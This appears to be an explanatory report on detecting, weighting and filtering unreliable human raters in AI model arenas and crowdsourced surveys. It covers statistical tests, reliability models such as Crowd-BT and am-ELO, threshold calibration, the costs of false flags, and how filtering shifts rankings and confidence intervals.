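SciArena has far fewer past votes to compare with than Chatbot Arena. By January 2026 it had 47 models, which form 1,081 pairs, and 20,832 votes, or about 19 per pair. The smallest possible p-value with 19 past votes is 1/20, so a single vote can add at most 6.0 to the sum. In January 2024, Chatbot Arena had about 200 votes per pair, so one very unusual vote could add 10.6. The test is therefore less useful for a new arena, or a new model on an old one, when each bad vote has the most influence on the ranking.

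Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also checked public votes by hand. Three of them reviewed 50 randomly chosen votes each and set aside 17 in total because they didn't know the subject well enough. Of the remaining 133 votes, they considered 98 (73.7%) clearly reasonable, 23 (17.3%) acceptable but open to argument, and 12 (9.0%) wrong. This kind of review is slow and relies on the reviewers' own opinions, but it can estimate the overall quality of a crowd's votes even when most people have voted too few times for a statistical test.

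*3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) describes a simpler test, used on a site where people compare 3D objects that AI models generated from pictures. Voters log in with an account on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The site uses a binomial test to compare each account's votes with the community consensus, and flags the account if its record has a probability below 0.00001. The test flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts.

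Ebert describes the result as 99.75% user authenticity, but the test flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts, or 0.38%, which leaves 99.62%. The word "authenticity" is a bigger problem, because the percentage counts every account the test missed as authentic.

The test could have missed many low-effort or dishonest raters. The median user cast 8 votes. If honest raters match the consensus 70% of the time, the chance of one going against it eight times in a row is 0.00007, which is not low enough for a flag. Under that assumption, at least half of the accounts cast too few votes to be flagged, however they voted. The test would typically need about 110 votes to flag a random clicker, who matches the consensus half the time, and only 3.7% of users cast more than 50.

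On the other hand, such a strict limit rarely flags honest raters by chance. If all 8,096 accounts had been honest and shared the same tastes, the expected number of false flags would have been less than 0.1. Nearly all of the 31 flagged accounts must therefore have differed from the crowd by more than chance, though perhaps for honest reasons.

### Giving unreliable raters less weight

A site can estimate how reliable each rater is and give unreliable raters less influence on the ranking instead of removing them. Judging a rater's reliability requires a ranking to compare their votes with, but that ranking depends on how much influence each rater has. A program can therefore estimate both together by searching for the ranking and reliabilities that make the actual votes most probable.

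Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, call their version Crowd-BT. It adds a number η, between 0 and 1, to the Bradley–Terry model for each rater. This is the probability that the rater reports the true preference rather than the opposite one. If *b* is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability that model *i* beats model *j*, then

P(rater *k* chooses *i* over *j*) = ηₖ*b* + (1 − ηₖ)(1 − *b*)

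For a rater with η = 1, this is the ordinary formula. With η = 0.5, the probability is always 50%, whatever the models' strengths, so the rater's votes have no effect on the ranking. With η = 0, every vote counts in reverse. When two models are evenly matched, a vote has 2η − 1 times the influence of an ordinary vote on their scores, which is 60% for a rater with η = 0.8.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, borrowed a different formula from educational testing, where it describes how well an exam question separates strong students from weak ones. Each rater gets a number θ, which multiplies the gap between the models' scores:

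P(rater *k* chooses *i* over *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θₖ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)))

A rater with a high θ notices small differences in quality, a rater with θ = 0 votes at random, and a rater with a negative θ tends to prefer the weaker model. A vote from a rater with a negative θ counts as a vote for the other model, as in Crowd-BT.

Crowd-BT and am-ELO describe different kinds of unreliable rater. Under Crowd-BT, a rater with η = 0.8 gets about 20% of votes wrong even when one model is overwhelmingly better, which fits someone who sometimes clicks without looking. Under am-ELO, a rater with a low but positive θ makes mistakes on close pairs but gets very easy ones right, as would someone who tries but can't judge fine differences. Crowd-BT's assumption seems closer to the truth for catching low-effort raters.

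#### Results for Crowd-BT

Chen, Bennett and colleagues simulated 100 raters of varying reliability who cast 4,000 votes on pairs drawn from 100 items. They measured how many pairs the final ranking ordered correctly. One version of the program started by treating every rater as perfect, and another started from each rater's results on five anchor items.

| Average η | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, all raters trusted at first | Crowd-BT, starting from five anchors |
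|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 88.2% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| 0.83 | 89.0% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| 0.67 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.50 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.33 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |
| 0.17 | 14.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

With good raters, the method gained less than three points because there was little to correct. Without anchors, the gain was largest when the average η was 0.5. In that crowd, some raters were mostly right and others mostly wrong, and the method could distinguish the two groups and reverse the votes of the second.

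When most raters were wrong, Crowd-BT without anchors produced an almost reversed ranking. Reversing the whole ranking and replacing every η with 1 − η leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so choosing between the two solutions requires information beyond the votes. Five anchors per rater were enough. am-ELO has the same ambiguity and resolves it by requiring the θ values to add up to 1, which amounts to assuming that most raters vote responsibly.

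The simulation favoured Crowd-BT because the simulated raters made mistakes exactly as the formula assumes. In a test with real people, 624 raters made 12,728 comparisons of the reading difficulty of 491 documents whose school grade level was already known. Crowd-BT put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for ordinary Bradley–Terry. The gain was small, but Chen, Bennett and colleagues note that the raters were fairly good to begin with.

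The program estimated that about half of these raters were perfect. They had cast only 20 votes each on average, and a short record can easily look perfect. The problem is worse with a single vote, because the most probable value of η is then 1 if the vote agrees with the ranking and 0 if it disagrees. If an honest visitor's only vote were for an underdog, Crowd-BT would count it as a vote for the favourite. An arena would have to assume at first that a new rater is probably reliable, and revise that assumption only as votes accumulate. Chen, Bennett and colleagues include a starting assumption of this kind in a second version of the method, which updates its estimates after every vote.

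#### Results for am-ELO

Liu, Li and colleagues set aside raters with few votes until those raters have cast more. They tested am-ELO on 33,000 Chatbot Arena votes from spring 2023, which came from about 13,000 IP addresses. Only 42 raters had cast at least 50 votes, so a rule like this would exclude almost everyone who uses an arena. Those 42 raters cast 4,321 votes, 13% of the total.

AUC measures how well a method predicts votes. It is the chance that the method gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen win than to a randomly chosen loss, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On votes from the most active users of a real arena, an ordinary fit that treated all raters alike scored 0.750, and am-ELO scored 0.758. The gain is only slightly larger than the margin of 0.007 reported for each score, so knowing who cast a vote hardly helped to predict it.

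The method did much better on simulated bad raters. Liu, Li and colleagues changed the votes of up to half of the raters. They turned all of some raters' votes into ties, swapped wins and losses for others, and gave a third group what they call random votes. The all-ties case barely affected any method's ranking. In the other cases, am-ELO's disagreement with the original ranking was about 30% of that of the ordinary methods. Flagging everyone with a negative θ identified the altered raters with an F1 score of about 90%. F1 combines the share of bad raters caught with the share of flags that are correct.

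But the simulated random raters never kept their original vote. If it was for model A, the simulation changed it to a tie half the time and to a vote for model B the other half, so these raters consistently opposed their original judgements. Real random clickers, by contrast, agree with an honest vote about half the time and should have a θ close to zero, sometimes slightly above it. A filter that flags only negative values would miss many of them.

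Liu, Li and colleagues also suggest that sites reward raters in proportion to θ, which seems unwise. They prove that raters with a higher θ cast votes that agree more closely with the overall ranking, so the site would be rewarding people for voting with the majority. Raters who understood the scheme would try to guess which answer other people liked.

### Honest raters with unusual tastes

All of these methods treat disagreement with the crowd as a sign of low quality. The assumption is reasonable when one answer is clearly better, but people also disagree because they want different things.

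In SciArena, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues had a second expert from a closely related field repeat the comparison for 400 questions, and the two experts agreed 82% of the time. They also asked experts to repeat their own comparisons after at least two weeks, and the answers matched 94% of the time. If carelessness had caused most of the disagreement, the experts would have contradicted themselves about as often as each other. They contradicted themselves only a third as often, which suggests that most of the disagreement reflected lasting differences in judgement. Some experts may have remembered their earlier choices, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

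In 3D Arena, professionals who animate objects or build games might hold a minority view because they need a clean mesh, the net of polygons that forms an object's surface. Ebert found that voters cared more about how an object looked. Models that add colour and texture had a 144-point advantage over those that don't, and IM-MA, a system designed to produce clean meshes, won only 19% of its votes. A game developer who inspects the mesh each time might choose IM-MA seven times in a row. At the crowd's 19% rate, the probability of that is just under 0.00001, the level at which the site flags an account. The site would then flag the developer, who may be its most careful voter.

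Reliability weights can treat such people even more harshly than a filter does, by reversing their votes instead of removing them. Suppose 80% of raters like thorough answers and choose model A over the terser model B 75% of the time. The other 20% like short answers and choose B 75% of the time. Model A wins 65% of all votes, a lead of 108 points on the arena scale. Because the second group usually disagrees with the majority, Crowd-BT may give them an η near 0. It would then count their votes for B as votes for A, and A's estimated win rate would rise to at least 75%, a lead of 191 points.

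Honest raters can also look unusual because of what they ask. Chatbot Arena's test compares a vote with all past votes on the same two models, regardless of the question. LMSYS used an AI judge to compare GPT-4 with the weaker Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. Someone who uses the site only to find films would therefore vote for Llama far more often than the average user, even if they shared everyone else's tastes. Comparing votes within one topic would reduce this problem, but there would be fewer past votes to compare against.

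Disagreement with other raters is stronger evidence of low effort or dishonesty on pairs where almost everyone agrees, because taste matters less there. It is also stronger evidence when the rater contradicts themselves on repeated pairs, because a rater with a real preference, like the game developer, would choose the clean mesh every time. Comparison with the crowd fails completely if a coordinated group cast many of the earlier votes.

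### Standards that change over time

Comparing new votes with old ones assumes that people still judge as they used to. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this assumption on 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They included only pairs of fixed model versions, so model updates could not cause a change in the votes.

For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both bad" votes rose steadily, by 1.71 percentage points a month. It averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Chen, Zheng and Zhu looked separately at the fourteen pairs that people had judged often in both years, and the share rose in every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Harder questions and changes to the website did not explain the increase.

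Individual raters seen over at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month, so new arrivals don't fully explain the increase in harshness. Later newcomers were also harsher from their first vote than earlier newcomers had been. Chen, Zheng and Zhu conclude that people expected more as AI models improved, though they can't rule out that voters were looking more closely at the answers.

Because of this change, a filter that compares a rater's use of "both bad" with old votes would wrongly flag many more honest raters. Suppose a site uses the 2023 rate of 15.5% as its baseline and flags anyone who presses the button at least 29 times in 100 votes. An honest rater who presses it at the 2023 rate has a 0.05% chance of being flagged, while one who presses it at the 2024 rate of 23.3% has an 11% chance.

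The choice between two models was much more stable. From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of votes with a winner did not change on average, with a margin of error of about two points either way over the whole period. Chatbot Arena's 2024 test depends mainly on which model won, so rising standards should affect it little. But this stability may not always hold. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points during 2023, when the site had fewer votes and a small set of early models. A stable average can also hide changes in individual pairs that cancel out.

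A site can deal with the drift by comparing raters only with others who voted in the same month, though this leaves fewer votes to compare with. It can also keep some unchanged models in circulation and use them to measure how standards are changing. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tried this on 18 models. For each model, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that change from the model's results. The average upward trend in "both bad" votes fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

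Neither correction removes the effect of experience. Within the same month, raters who had already voted at least ten times chose "both bad" 2.56 points more often than those who had voted less. Experienced raters are also the ones with enough votes for a statistical test to flag them, so a site should compare them with one another rather than with the whole crowd.

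## Setting thresholds and counting the cost of false flags

Every filter needs a threshold, a value beyond which it flags a vote or a rater. Organisers often choose one that merely sounds strict. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a study of AI judges for very long videos, discarded all of a worker's ratings after one wrong answer on an attention check. The workers answered all 40 checks correctly, so the rule removed nobody. But even with that perfect score, honest workers could have a true error rate as high as 7%. At that rate, an honest worker who sees ten checks has about an even chance of losing all their ratings.

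### Testing a filter on known raters

Calibrating a filter means testing it on raters whose behaviour the organiser already knows. This requires a group of bad raters and a group of honest ones, and neither is easy to find.

One way to get examples of dishonest raters is to ask people to cheat. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) studied survey participants who let a chatbot write their answers. It began with a pilot in which some of 88 student volunteers were told to do this, but they were poor stand-ins for real cheaters. Some left in chatbot answers several paragraphs long, which were easy to spot. Online participants also often browse other websites during a survey, but these students didn't. A detector tuned on the students would therefore have seemed more accurate than it was.

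Searching by hand finds real cheats, but mostly the obvious ones, so LMSYS's trial on 25 hand-picked anomalous users can't show how many less obvious random clickers its test would catch. One strength of the trial is that LMSYS chose these users by their prompts, while its test used only their votes. If an organiser instead labels people as bad because they disagree with the majority, a filter for disagreement will look excellent even if every one of them was honest.

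A random sample of ordinary raters, manually reviewed to remove the bad ones, makes a better honest group than staff or experts. Staff and experts are often more careful than ordinary honest raters, so using them makes the filter seem to produce fewer false flags than it really does. The sample also has to be large. If a filter flags none of 25 honest raters, its true false-flag rate could still be 11%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 honest raters with none flagged.

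The organiser then tries a range of thresholds and plots an ROC curve, which shows the share of bad raters caught against the share of honest raters flagged. LMSYS's two settings are two points on such a curve. The strict one caught 52% of the anomalous users and flagged 4% of the normal ones, and the loose one caught 84% and flagged 32%.

An organiser can't judge a threshold on the same raters used to choose it, because the best result among many candidates is partly luck. If an organiser tries 20 unrelated rules on 25 honest raters, and every rule has a true false-flag rate of 10%, there is a 77% chance that at least one rule flags nobody and looks perfect. The organiser should therefore choose the threshold on one half of the raters and measure its errors on the other half. All of a rater's votes have to stay in the same half, or the test will include raters who were used to choose the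 threshold. A second test on raters from a later month would show whether the threshold still works after habits change.

The organiser should also write the rule down before seeing any ranking that uses it. Someone who has seen the leaderboard under several thresholds can justify the one that puts a favourite first, perhaps without realising that this is why they chose it. For the same reason, people who review raters by hand shouldn't see which models those raters voted for.

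### When most raters are honest

On a real site honest raters usually outnumber bad ones, unlike in LMSYS's trial, and this changes what a flag means. If *b* is the share of raters who are bad, *c* the share of those the filter catches, and *f* the share of honest raters it flags, then

share of flags that are right = *bc* / [*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

Suppose a site has 10,000 raters and 2% of them are bad. With LMSYS's two pairs of error rates, the result is:

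| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Bad raters caught, out of 200 | 168 | 104 |
| Honest raters flagged, out of 9,800 | 3,136 | 392 |
| Share of flags that are right | 5% | 21% |
| Bad raters among those who remain | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The loose setting leaves a pool with a smaller share of dishonest raters, but it removes a third of all raters, nearly all of them honest. Even at the strict setting, about four in five flags are false. For half the flags to be correct, the share of honest raters flagged would have to fall from 4% to about 1%, and a trial with 25 honest users is far too small to confirm a rate that low.

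If 40% of raters were bad, 64% of the flags from the loose setting would be correct, compared with 90% from the strict one. A threshold that works well on a paid platform with many bad raters can therefore produce a much higher share of false flags on a volunteer site with few.

The strict setting flags about 5% of raters in the example, although only 2% are bad, and it would flag 4% of a crowd with no bad raters at all. Exclusion rates are therefore poor estimates of how many people cheat. An organiser who knows the filter's error rates can correct for them:

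*b* = (share of raters flagged − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

When bad raters are rare, the corrected estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-flag rate. If the true rate were 5% instead of 4%, the estimate for this site would drop from 2% to zero.

### How common bad raters are

Estimates of cheating on paid platforms range from about 2% to more than 80%. Eickhoff and de Vries found that workers cheated on 37.3% of sets when judging whether web pages suited a search query, but on only 2.2% in a longer survey about whether pages were suitable for children. They suggested that simple, repetitive jobs attract people who want quick money. Adding questions with known answers to the search task lowered its rate to 28.4%, and also changing both the page and the query every time lowered it to 18.5%. Preference voting is more like the search task than the survey. The 2.2% may be mostly false flags,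 because an honest worker who agrees with the majority on 80% of questions would still have about a 3% chance of disagreeing on at least half of a set of ten and being counted as a cheater.

The platform matters as much as the task. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people on each. They suspected under 10% of the Prolific participants, and over 80% of those on Mechanical Turk, of using a chatbot to help with at least one written answer. They had no proof in individual cases, but the gap is much too large to be due to chance.

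These are shares of people or of sets of answers, whereas the contamination share ε is a share of votes, which can be very different. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to records of 712,930 study submissions. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions. Just 21 workers (5%) made 64% of the assisted submissions. Removing everyone who had ever used ChatGPT on a study would exclude two thirds of the workers, while removing only those 21 would cut the rate of assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%. The 1% figure is not an estimate of cheating on Prolific as a whole, because all 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, many also used other AI services, and the study instructions did not always forbid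 such help.

A few people can also make a crowd look worse than it is. *Death Concerns, Benefit-Finding, and Well-Being During the COVID-19 Pandemic* began with 322 responses from Mechanical Turk, and 68 of them (21%) came from a single worker account. If every other account responded once, that account made up only 0.4% of the raters.

The researchers removed 62% of the Mechanical Turk sample for these and other suspect responses, but only 10% of a second sample, made up of students who took part for course credit. The students had little to gain from rushing, so they are perhaps the closest group in these surveys to unpaid visitors. There is little evidence from arenas themselves. The test at 3D Arena flagged 0.38% of accounts but could not have caught most casual cheats, and the off-topic checks in RSI Arena suggested that between 0% and 7% of votes were guesses. Arena does not report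 in its evaluation policy how many raters it removes as anomalous. It seems reasonable to start by assuming that a few per cent of votes on a volunteer site are bad, though Zhao and colleagues were right that nobody has measured the share properly.

### Adding up the evidence

A rater may look slightly odd on several signals without failing any of them. To combine this evidence, the organiser can calculate a likelihood ratio for each result, which is its frequency among bad raters in the calibration data divided by its frequency among honest raters. A ratio of 6 means that the result is six times as common among bad raters, and a ratio below 1 counts in the rater's favour. If the signals are independent, the organiser can multiply the ratios to get a combined ratio for the rater.

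The table is for a rater with 25 ordinary votes and five anchors. Its shares for time and repetition are invented, standing in for results from a calibration trial. The other two are calculated by assuming that low-effort raters choose at random, while honest raters miss 2% of anchors and agree with the majority on 90% of clear pairs.

| Signal | This rater's result | Low-effort raters with this result | Honest raters with this result | Ratio | Log₁₀ |
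|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a third of votes below the minimum time | 30% | 5% | 6.0 | 0.78 |
| Repetition | No unusual runs | 75% | 99% | 0.76 | −0.12 |
| Anchors | 4 of 5 right | 15.6% | 9.2% | 1.7 | 0.23 |
| Agreement | With the majority on 7 of 10 clear pairs | 11.7% | 5.7% | 2.0 | 0.31 |
| Total | | | | 16 | 1.20 |

The missed anchor barely changes the odds, because a guesser is also unlikely to get exactly four out of five right. The full record is about 16 times as probable from a low-effort rater as from an honest one.

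Whether that is enough depends on the share of low-effort raters in the crowd, because the ratio multiplies the prior odds. If 2% of raters are low-effort, the prior odds are 1 to 49, and the evidence raises the probability that this rater is low-effort from 2% to 24%. If 20% are, the same evidence raises it from 20% to 80%. A missing signal, such as anchors for a visitor who never saw one, adds zero to the total.

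The organiser still has to decide which probability deserves a flag, and that depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If a false flag costs *F* and a miss costs *M*, flagging is the cheaper choice when the probability that the rater is bad exceeds

*F* / (*F* + *M*)

In *Analyzing Costs and Accuracy of Validation Mechanisms for Crowdsourcing Platforms*, Hirth, Hoßfeld and Tran-Gia (2012) assigned a penalty to each mistake. For routine work they set both penalties at 1, which implies a threshold of 50%. Their example of more demanding work was writing forum posts that secretly advertise a product. They set the penalty for approving a bad post at 20, since the forum might expose the employer, and the penalty for rejecting a good one at 5. Those penalties imply a threshold of 20%. On a site where 2% of raters are low-effort, the rater in the table would be flagged at the 20% threshold but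 not at the 50% threshold.

#### Signals that overlap

Multiplying the ratios counts the same evidence twice if two signals measure the same thing. Suppose the organiser adds a second timing measure, such as the median time per vote, that also has a ratio of 6. The combined ratio rises from 16 to 94, and on the site with 20% low-effort raters the probability goes from 80% to 96%, although the organiser has learned almost nothing new.

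People who fail one check often fail others. In *Mapping sleep disturbance and nap desire to dimensions of psychopathology*, 831 people answered three trick items, such as whether they sleep on a pillow made of spaghetti. The items had 26, 75 and 92 failures. If the failures had been independent, about 180 people would have failed at least one item, but only 126 did. This overlap would be expected if the items all detect inattention, but it also makes a second failure weaker evidence than the first.

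Two signals of carelessness can have the same innocent cause. An expert who spots a factual error in the second line votes quickly and often disagrees with a crowd that missed it. Overlapping signals can also hide bad raters. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of how harmful people find AI-generated images, used harmless images as attention checks, so a rater who always pressed "not harmful" would pass every check and look perfectly consistent. To catch such raters, the study also flagged anyone who chose that answer more than 35 times.

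With enough labelled raters, an organiser can avoid the problem by measuring how often each combination of results occurs, or by fitting a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each signal while accounting for the others. With only a few dozen, it is safer to use one measure of each kind and treat the total as a rough score.

#### Rules that count flags

Many projects skip the arithmetic and act when a rater fails several checks. The organisers of *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* removed more than 350 annotators who had failed more than one quality or performance check. Suppose a project uses four independent signals, each of which flags 5% of honest raters and 50% of bad ones:

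| Rule | Honest raters removed | Bad raters removed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one flag | 19% | 94% |
| Any two flags | 1.4% | 69% |
| Any three flags | 0.05% | 31% |

The "any two" rule looks like a good compromise and is easy to explain to the people it affects, but it also depends on the signals being independent. If two signals always flag the same honest people, the rule removes 5% of honest raters instead of 1.4%.

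A fixed two-flag rule also ignores how strong each piece of evidence is. The rater in the earlier example might get no flags, while someone who narrowly fails two checks but gets 20 of 20 anchors correct is removed. Random guessing almost never produces 20 correct anchors, and that result would subtract about 5.8 from a log-likelihood total, far more than two weak signals could add. The rule is reasonable for a small project with no calibration data if a person reviews each case before removing anyone.

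### Honest raters who get flagged

A time filter is most likely to wrongly flag fast readers. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared pairs of stories of about 500 words each and rated them on six dimensions. The lowest median time for any annotator was 108 seconds per pair, which means reading over 550 words a minute even if the ratings took no time. The researchers kept one unusually fast annotator, partly because that person's pace stayed steady through all 60 pairs. A steady pace suggests that the annotator didn't give up halfway, but someone who skimmed every story from the start would also have a steady pace. Agreement with other annotators on pairs where one story was clearly better would have been better evidence of careful reading.

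People who use assistive technology can fail quality checks for reasons unrelated to attention. A blind rater with a screen reader may listen at several times normal speaking speed and never scroll or move a mouse, so a site that treats scrolling as proof of reading would wrongly flag them. Second-language readers tend to be slow, so minimum times rarely affect them, but they may miss an anchor that depends on an idiom or disagree with native speakers about which answer sounds natural. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* assessed quality partly within groups of 500 annotators who shared a country and a language, which is at least a fairer comparison.

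Several survey studies have measured whether excluding people who fail attention checks changes who remains in the sample. Siritzky, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology*, compared 33 people who repeatedly failed checks with 919 who passed them all. Those who failed reported more symptoms of ADHD, autism and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and more impulsivity. A filter may well remove such people more often, but random answering could also produce this result. Someone who ticks boxes at random gets a middling score on every questionnaire, which looks like a symptom on a scale where most people score low.

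Age and race are less open to this objection. The 218 people whom *Understanding, Trusting, and Applying Scientific Insights to Improve Your Health* excluded as inattentive were younger and had lower incomes than those who stayed, but did not differ in gender or education. *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research*, a review of earlier work, also found that older people passed checks more often, as did women and participants from the United States. *Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources* found that US students who identified as Black failed checks more often. *Negative interpretation bias and emotional responses to positive contexts* excluded 65 of 203 undergraduates, mostly for failing one of five checks, and the excluded students were more likely than the rest to be Black or Middle Eastern. Neither student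 study found a difference in age or gender.

The flags may still be correct, since younger people may pay less attention or more often answer on a phone in a noisy room. But removing flagged raters changes the sample either way, which can affect a ranking if the groups prefer different models. Suppose a group makes up 20% of raters and chooses model A 40% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 60% of the time. If a filter removes 30% of the group and 10% of the others, A's lead grows from 42 to 47 points on the arena scale, and five points can make a difference of several places near the top.

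Removing people who fail checks doesn't always improve the data. *Data Quality and Study Compliance* compared all 407 students with the 352 who failed no checks. Internal consistency, which measures how well a questionnaire's items agree with one another, rose from 0.931 to 0.935 for a questionnaire on worry and fell slightly for one on stress.

### Refusing to pay

A false flag can cost a paid worker money. Buchholz and Latorre found that excluding cheats improved the results of their speech tests, but an employer can exclude a worker's data and still pay for the work. There is good reason to do so when cheats are rare, because most flags may then be false. If four in five flags are false, refusing to pay everyone flagged would mostly deny wages to people who did the work, while excluding their data by mistake would lose the study a few judgements.

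An unfair rejection can cost a worker much more than one fee. Platforms record the share of each worker's tasks that employers approve, and many jobs require a high rate. Xu and Malkin accepted only people with rates above 98%, and on Mechanical Turk they also required at least 100 approved tasks. For someone who has done about 100 tasks, two or three unfair rejections are enough to rule out such jobs. The cost model of Hirth and colleagues includes a cost for rejecting good work because the worker may stop working for that employer. It leaves out the worker's losses, so it understates the full cost of rejection.

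The argument for refusing payment is that cheats otherwise earn the same as everyone else. Sehgal and colleagues found that employers approved 99.6% of submissions with AI help and 99.7% of the rest. Employers paid for all 60 submissions where the instructions clearly banned such help and a payment decision had been made. Approval rates are then little help in identifying careful workers. When Eickhoff and de Vries raised their required approval rate from 95% to 99%, the share of cheating fell only from 28.4% to 26.2%. They blamed this partly on employers who approve everything and filter the data afterwards, so paying everyone makes approval rates less useful to other employers.

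Still, an employer can act on a flag without withholding pay. Xu and Malkin paid everyone regardless of suspicion, and an employer can do the same and not invite suspected workers again. Sehgal and colleagues want platforms to combine quality signals about each worker across many studies, which would give far better evidence than any one employer has. Refusing to pay makes sense when the evidence is direct, such as 68 submissions from one account to a survey that allowed only one, and the worker has had a chance to reply. By the earlier formula, an employer who thinks cheating an honest worker is 99 times as bad as paying a dishonest one should be at least 99% sure that a worker was dishonest before refusing to pay.

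### Drop, review or report both

Dropping flagged votes automatically takes little effort, and on a volunteer site nobody loses wages. Visitors can't object, because they don't know their votes were dropped. On a paid job, flagged raters may lose wages and the organiser may have to pay for replacement ratings. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, removed annotators who repeatedly failed checks and had others redo their work. Accuracy on the checks was over 97% in the final dataset, though removing the people who failed would have raised that figure even if their replacements were no better.

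Manual review of flagged raters can prevent honest ones from being removed. *Whose View of Safety?* flagged raters for low accuracy on checks, a total time under 20 minutes, fewer than two written comments, or inconsistent ratings. A reviewer then looked at each case. Times of under 10 to 15 seconds per item with occasional long pauses counted against a rater, while thoughtful comments could be a reason to keep one.

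Suppose a reviewer correctly identifies 90% of bad raters and mistakes 5% of honest ones for bad, and these errors are independent of the filter's. On the site with 10,000 raters, the strict setting flags 496 people, of whom the reviewer correctly confirms 94 as bad and wrongly confirms about 20. Bad raters make up 21% of those flagged and 83% of those confirmed. At five minutes per case, the review takes about 41 hours, compared with 275 hours under the loose setting.

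Hirth and colleagues compared two ways of using crowd workers to check results. In the first, several workers do the same task and the majority answer wins. In the second, one worker does the task, a control group votes on whether to accept the result, and another worker redoes the task if the group rejects it. With groups of the same size, the two schemes tell right results from wrong ones equally well, so the choice depends on cost. For the forum posts, a worker earned 5 units for writing one and 1 for checking one. If a tenth of all answers are wrong, their formulas give an expected cost, including penalties, of about 23 units for five workers who all write posts and 10 for one writer with five checkers.

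Checking a preference vote takes as much work as casting one, because the checker has to read both outputs. When a check costs as much as the task itself, the majority scheme is cheaper for routine work. Checks can be cheaper when annotators also give written reasons, because judging a short explanation can take much less time than comparing two long answers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, auditors graded annotators' explanations as high, medium or low quality.

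The third option is to publish results with and without the flagged raters, as Siritzky and colleagues recommend. *The illusion of moral decline* reports that one of its studies, which asked people whether morality had declined, excluded 165 of 512 participants for failed checks or inconsistent answers, and that this did not meaningfully change the results. Reporting this is more useful than defending the thresholds at length, because readers who think the rules too strict can see that they made no meaningful difference. An arena could do the same by publishing a second leaderboard that includes the votes it normally removes. If two models swap places between the two versions, their order depends on the filter, and the site should say so next to their names.

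## How filtering changes scores, confidence intervals and ranks

A site can show how much a filter affects its ranking by publishing the ranking with and without the flagged raters. Part of the difference is predictable, because random votes affect scores and confidence intervals in a simple way.

### Random votes shrink the gaps

Suppose honest raters prefer model A to model B with probability *p*, and a share ε of all votes are coin tosses. A's expected share of all votes is then

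(1 − ε)*p* + ε/2

Subtracting one half from this leaves (1 − ε)(*p* − ½), so A's margin above 50% shrinks by a fraction equal to the share of random votes. If A wins 60% of honest votes and 10% of all votes are random, A wins 59% overall, and its margin falls from ten percentage points to nine.

On the arena scale, large gaps shrink by a bigger proportion than small ones:

| A's share of honest votes | Gap with no random votes | Gap with 10% random votes | Gap with 20% random votes |
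|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 6.9 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| 60% | 70 | 63 | 56 |
| 80% | 241 | 210 | 182 |
| 95% | 512 | 392 | 315 |

In the last row, B gets 5% of the honest votes but half of the random ones. When 10% of all votes are random, B's share nearly doubles to 9.5%, so B looks much closer to A than it is.

If every pair has the same share of random votes, two models that are compared directly keep the same order on average. The order can change if some models receive a larger share of random votes than others. Suppose two equally good models each win 60% of honest votes against the same opponent. The first receives no random votes and scores 70 points above the opponent, while the second scores only 63 points above it because 10% of its votes are random. That seven-point difference is as large as the lead of the top text model over the second in mid-November 2026.

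The number of points a model loses to random votes also depends on its opponents. Suppose A wins 80% of honest votes against B, and B wins 80% against C, which puts A 482 points above C. If 10% of votes are random, the A–B and B–C gaps shrink to 210 points each, or 420 in total, but direct votes between A and C imply a gap of only 376. The Bradley–Terry fit gives a gap between these two figures, so A's score depends on how often it meets C. A strong model that mostly faces weak opponents loses more points than an equally strong one that mostly faces its peers.

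The formula assumes that every vote has a winner. About 36% of the Chatbot Arena votes that Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied were ties or "both bad". The formula still works if each of these counts as half a win, *p* is the average result of an honest vote, and random votes favour neither model.

### Why removing random votes widens the interval

A filter also reduces the number of votes, and fewer votes mean a wider confidence interval. Kovuru and Jannu (2026), in *CoArena*, describe an arena for AI agents that operate a computer and give the formula for two models that meet only each other. The 95% interval around the gap extends on each side by

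1.96 × 173.72 / √(*np*(1 − *p*))

where *n* is the number of votes and *p* is the share won by one of the models. The 173.72 converts Bradley–Terry strengths to the arena scale.

Take 2,000 votes, of which 1,800 are honest and 200 are random. The better model wins 60% of the honest votes.

| Votes in the fit | Better model's share | Gap and interval | Gap divided by half the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
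| All 2,000 | 59% | 63 ± 15.5 | 4.1 |
| 1,800 (all random votes removed) | 60% | 70 ± 16.4 | 4.3 |
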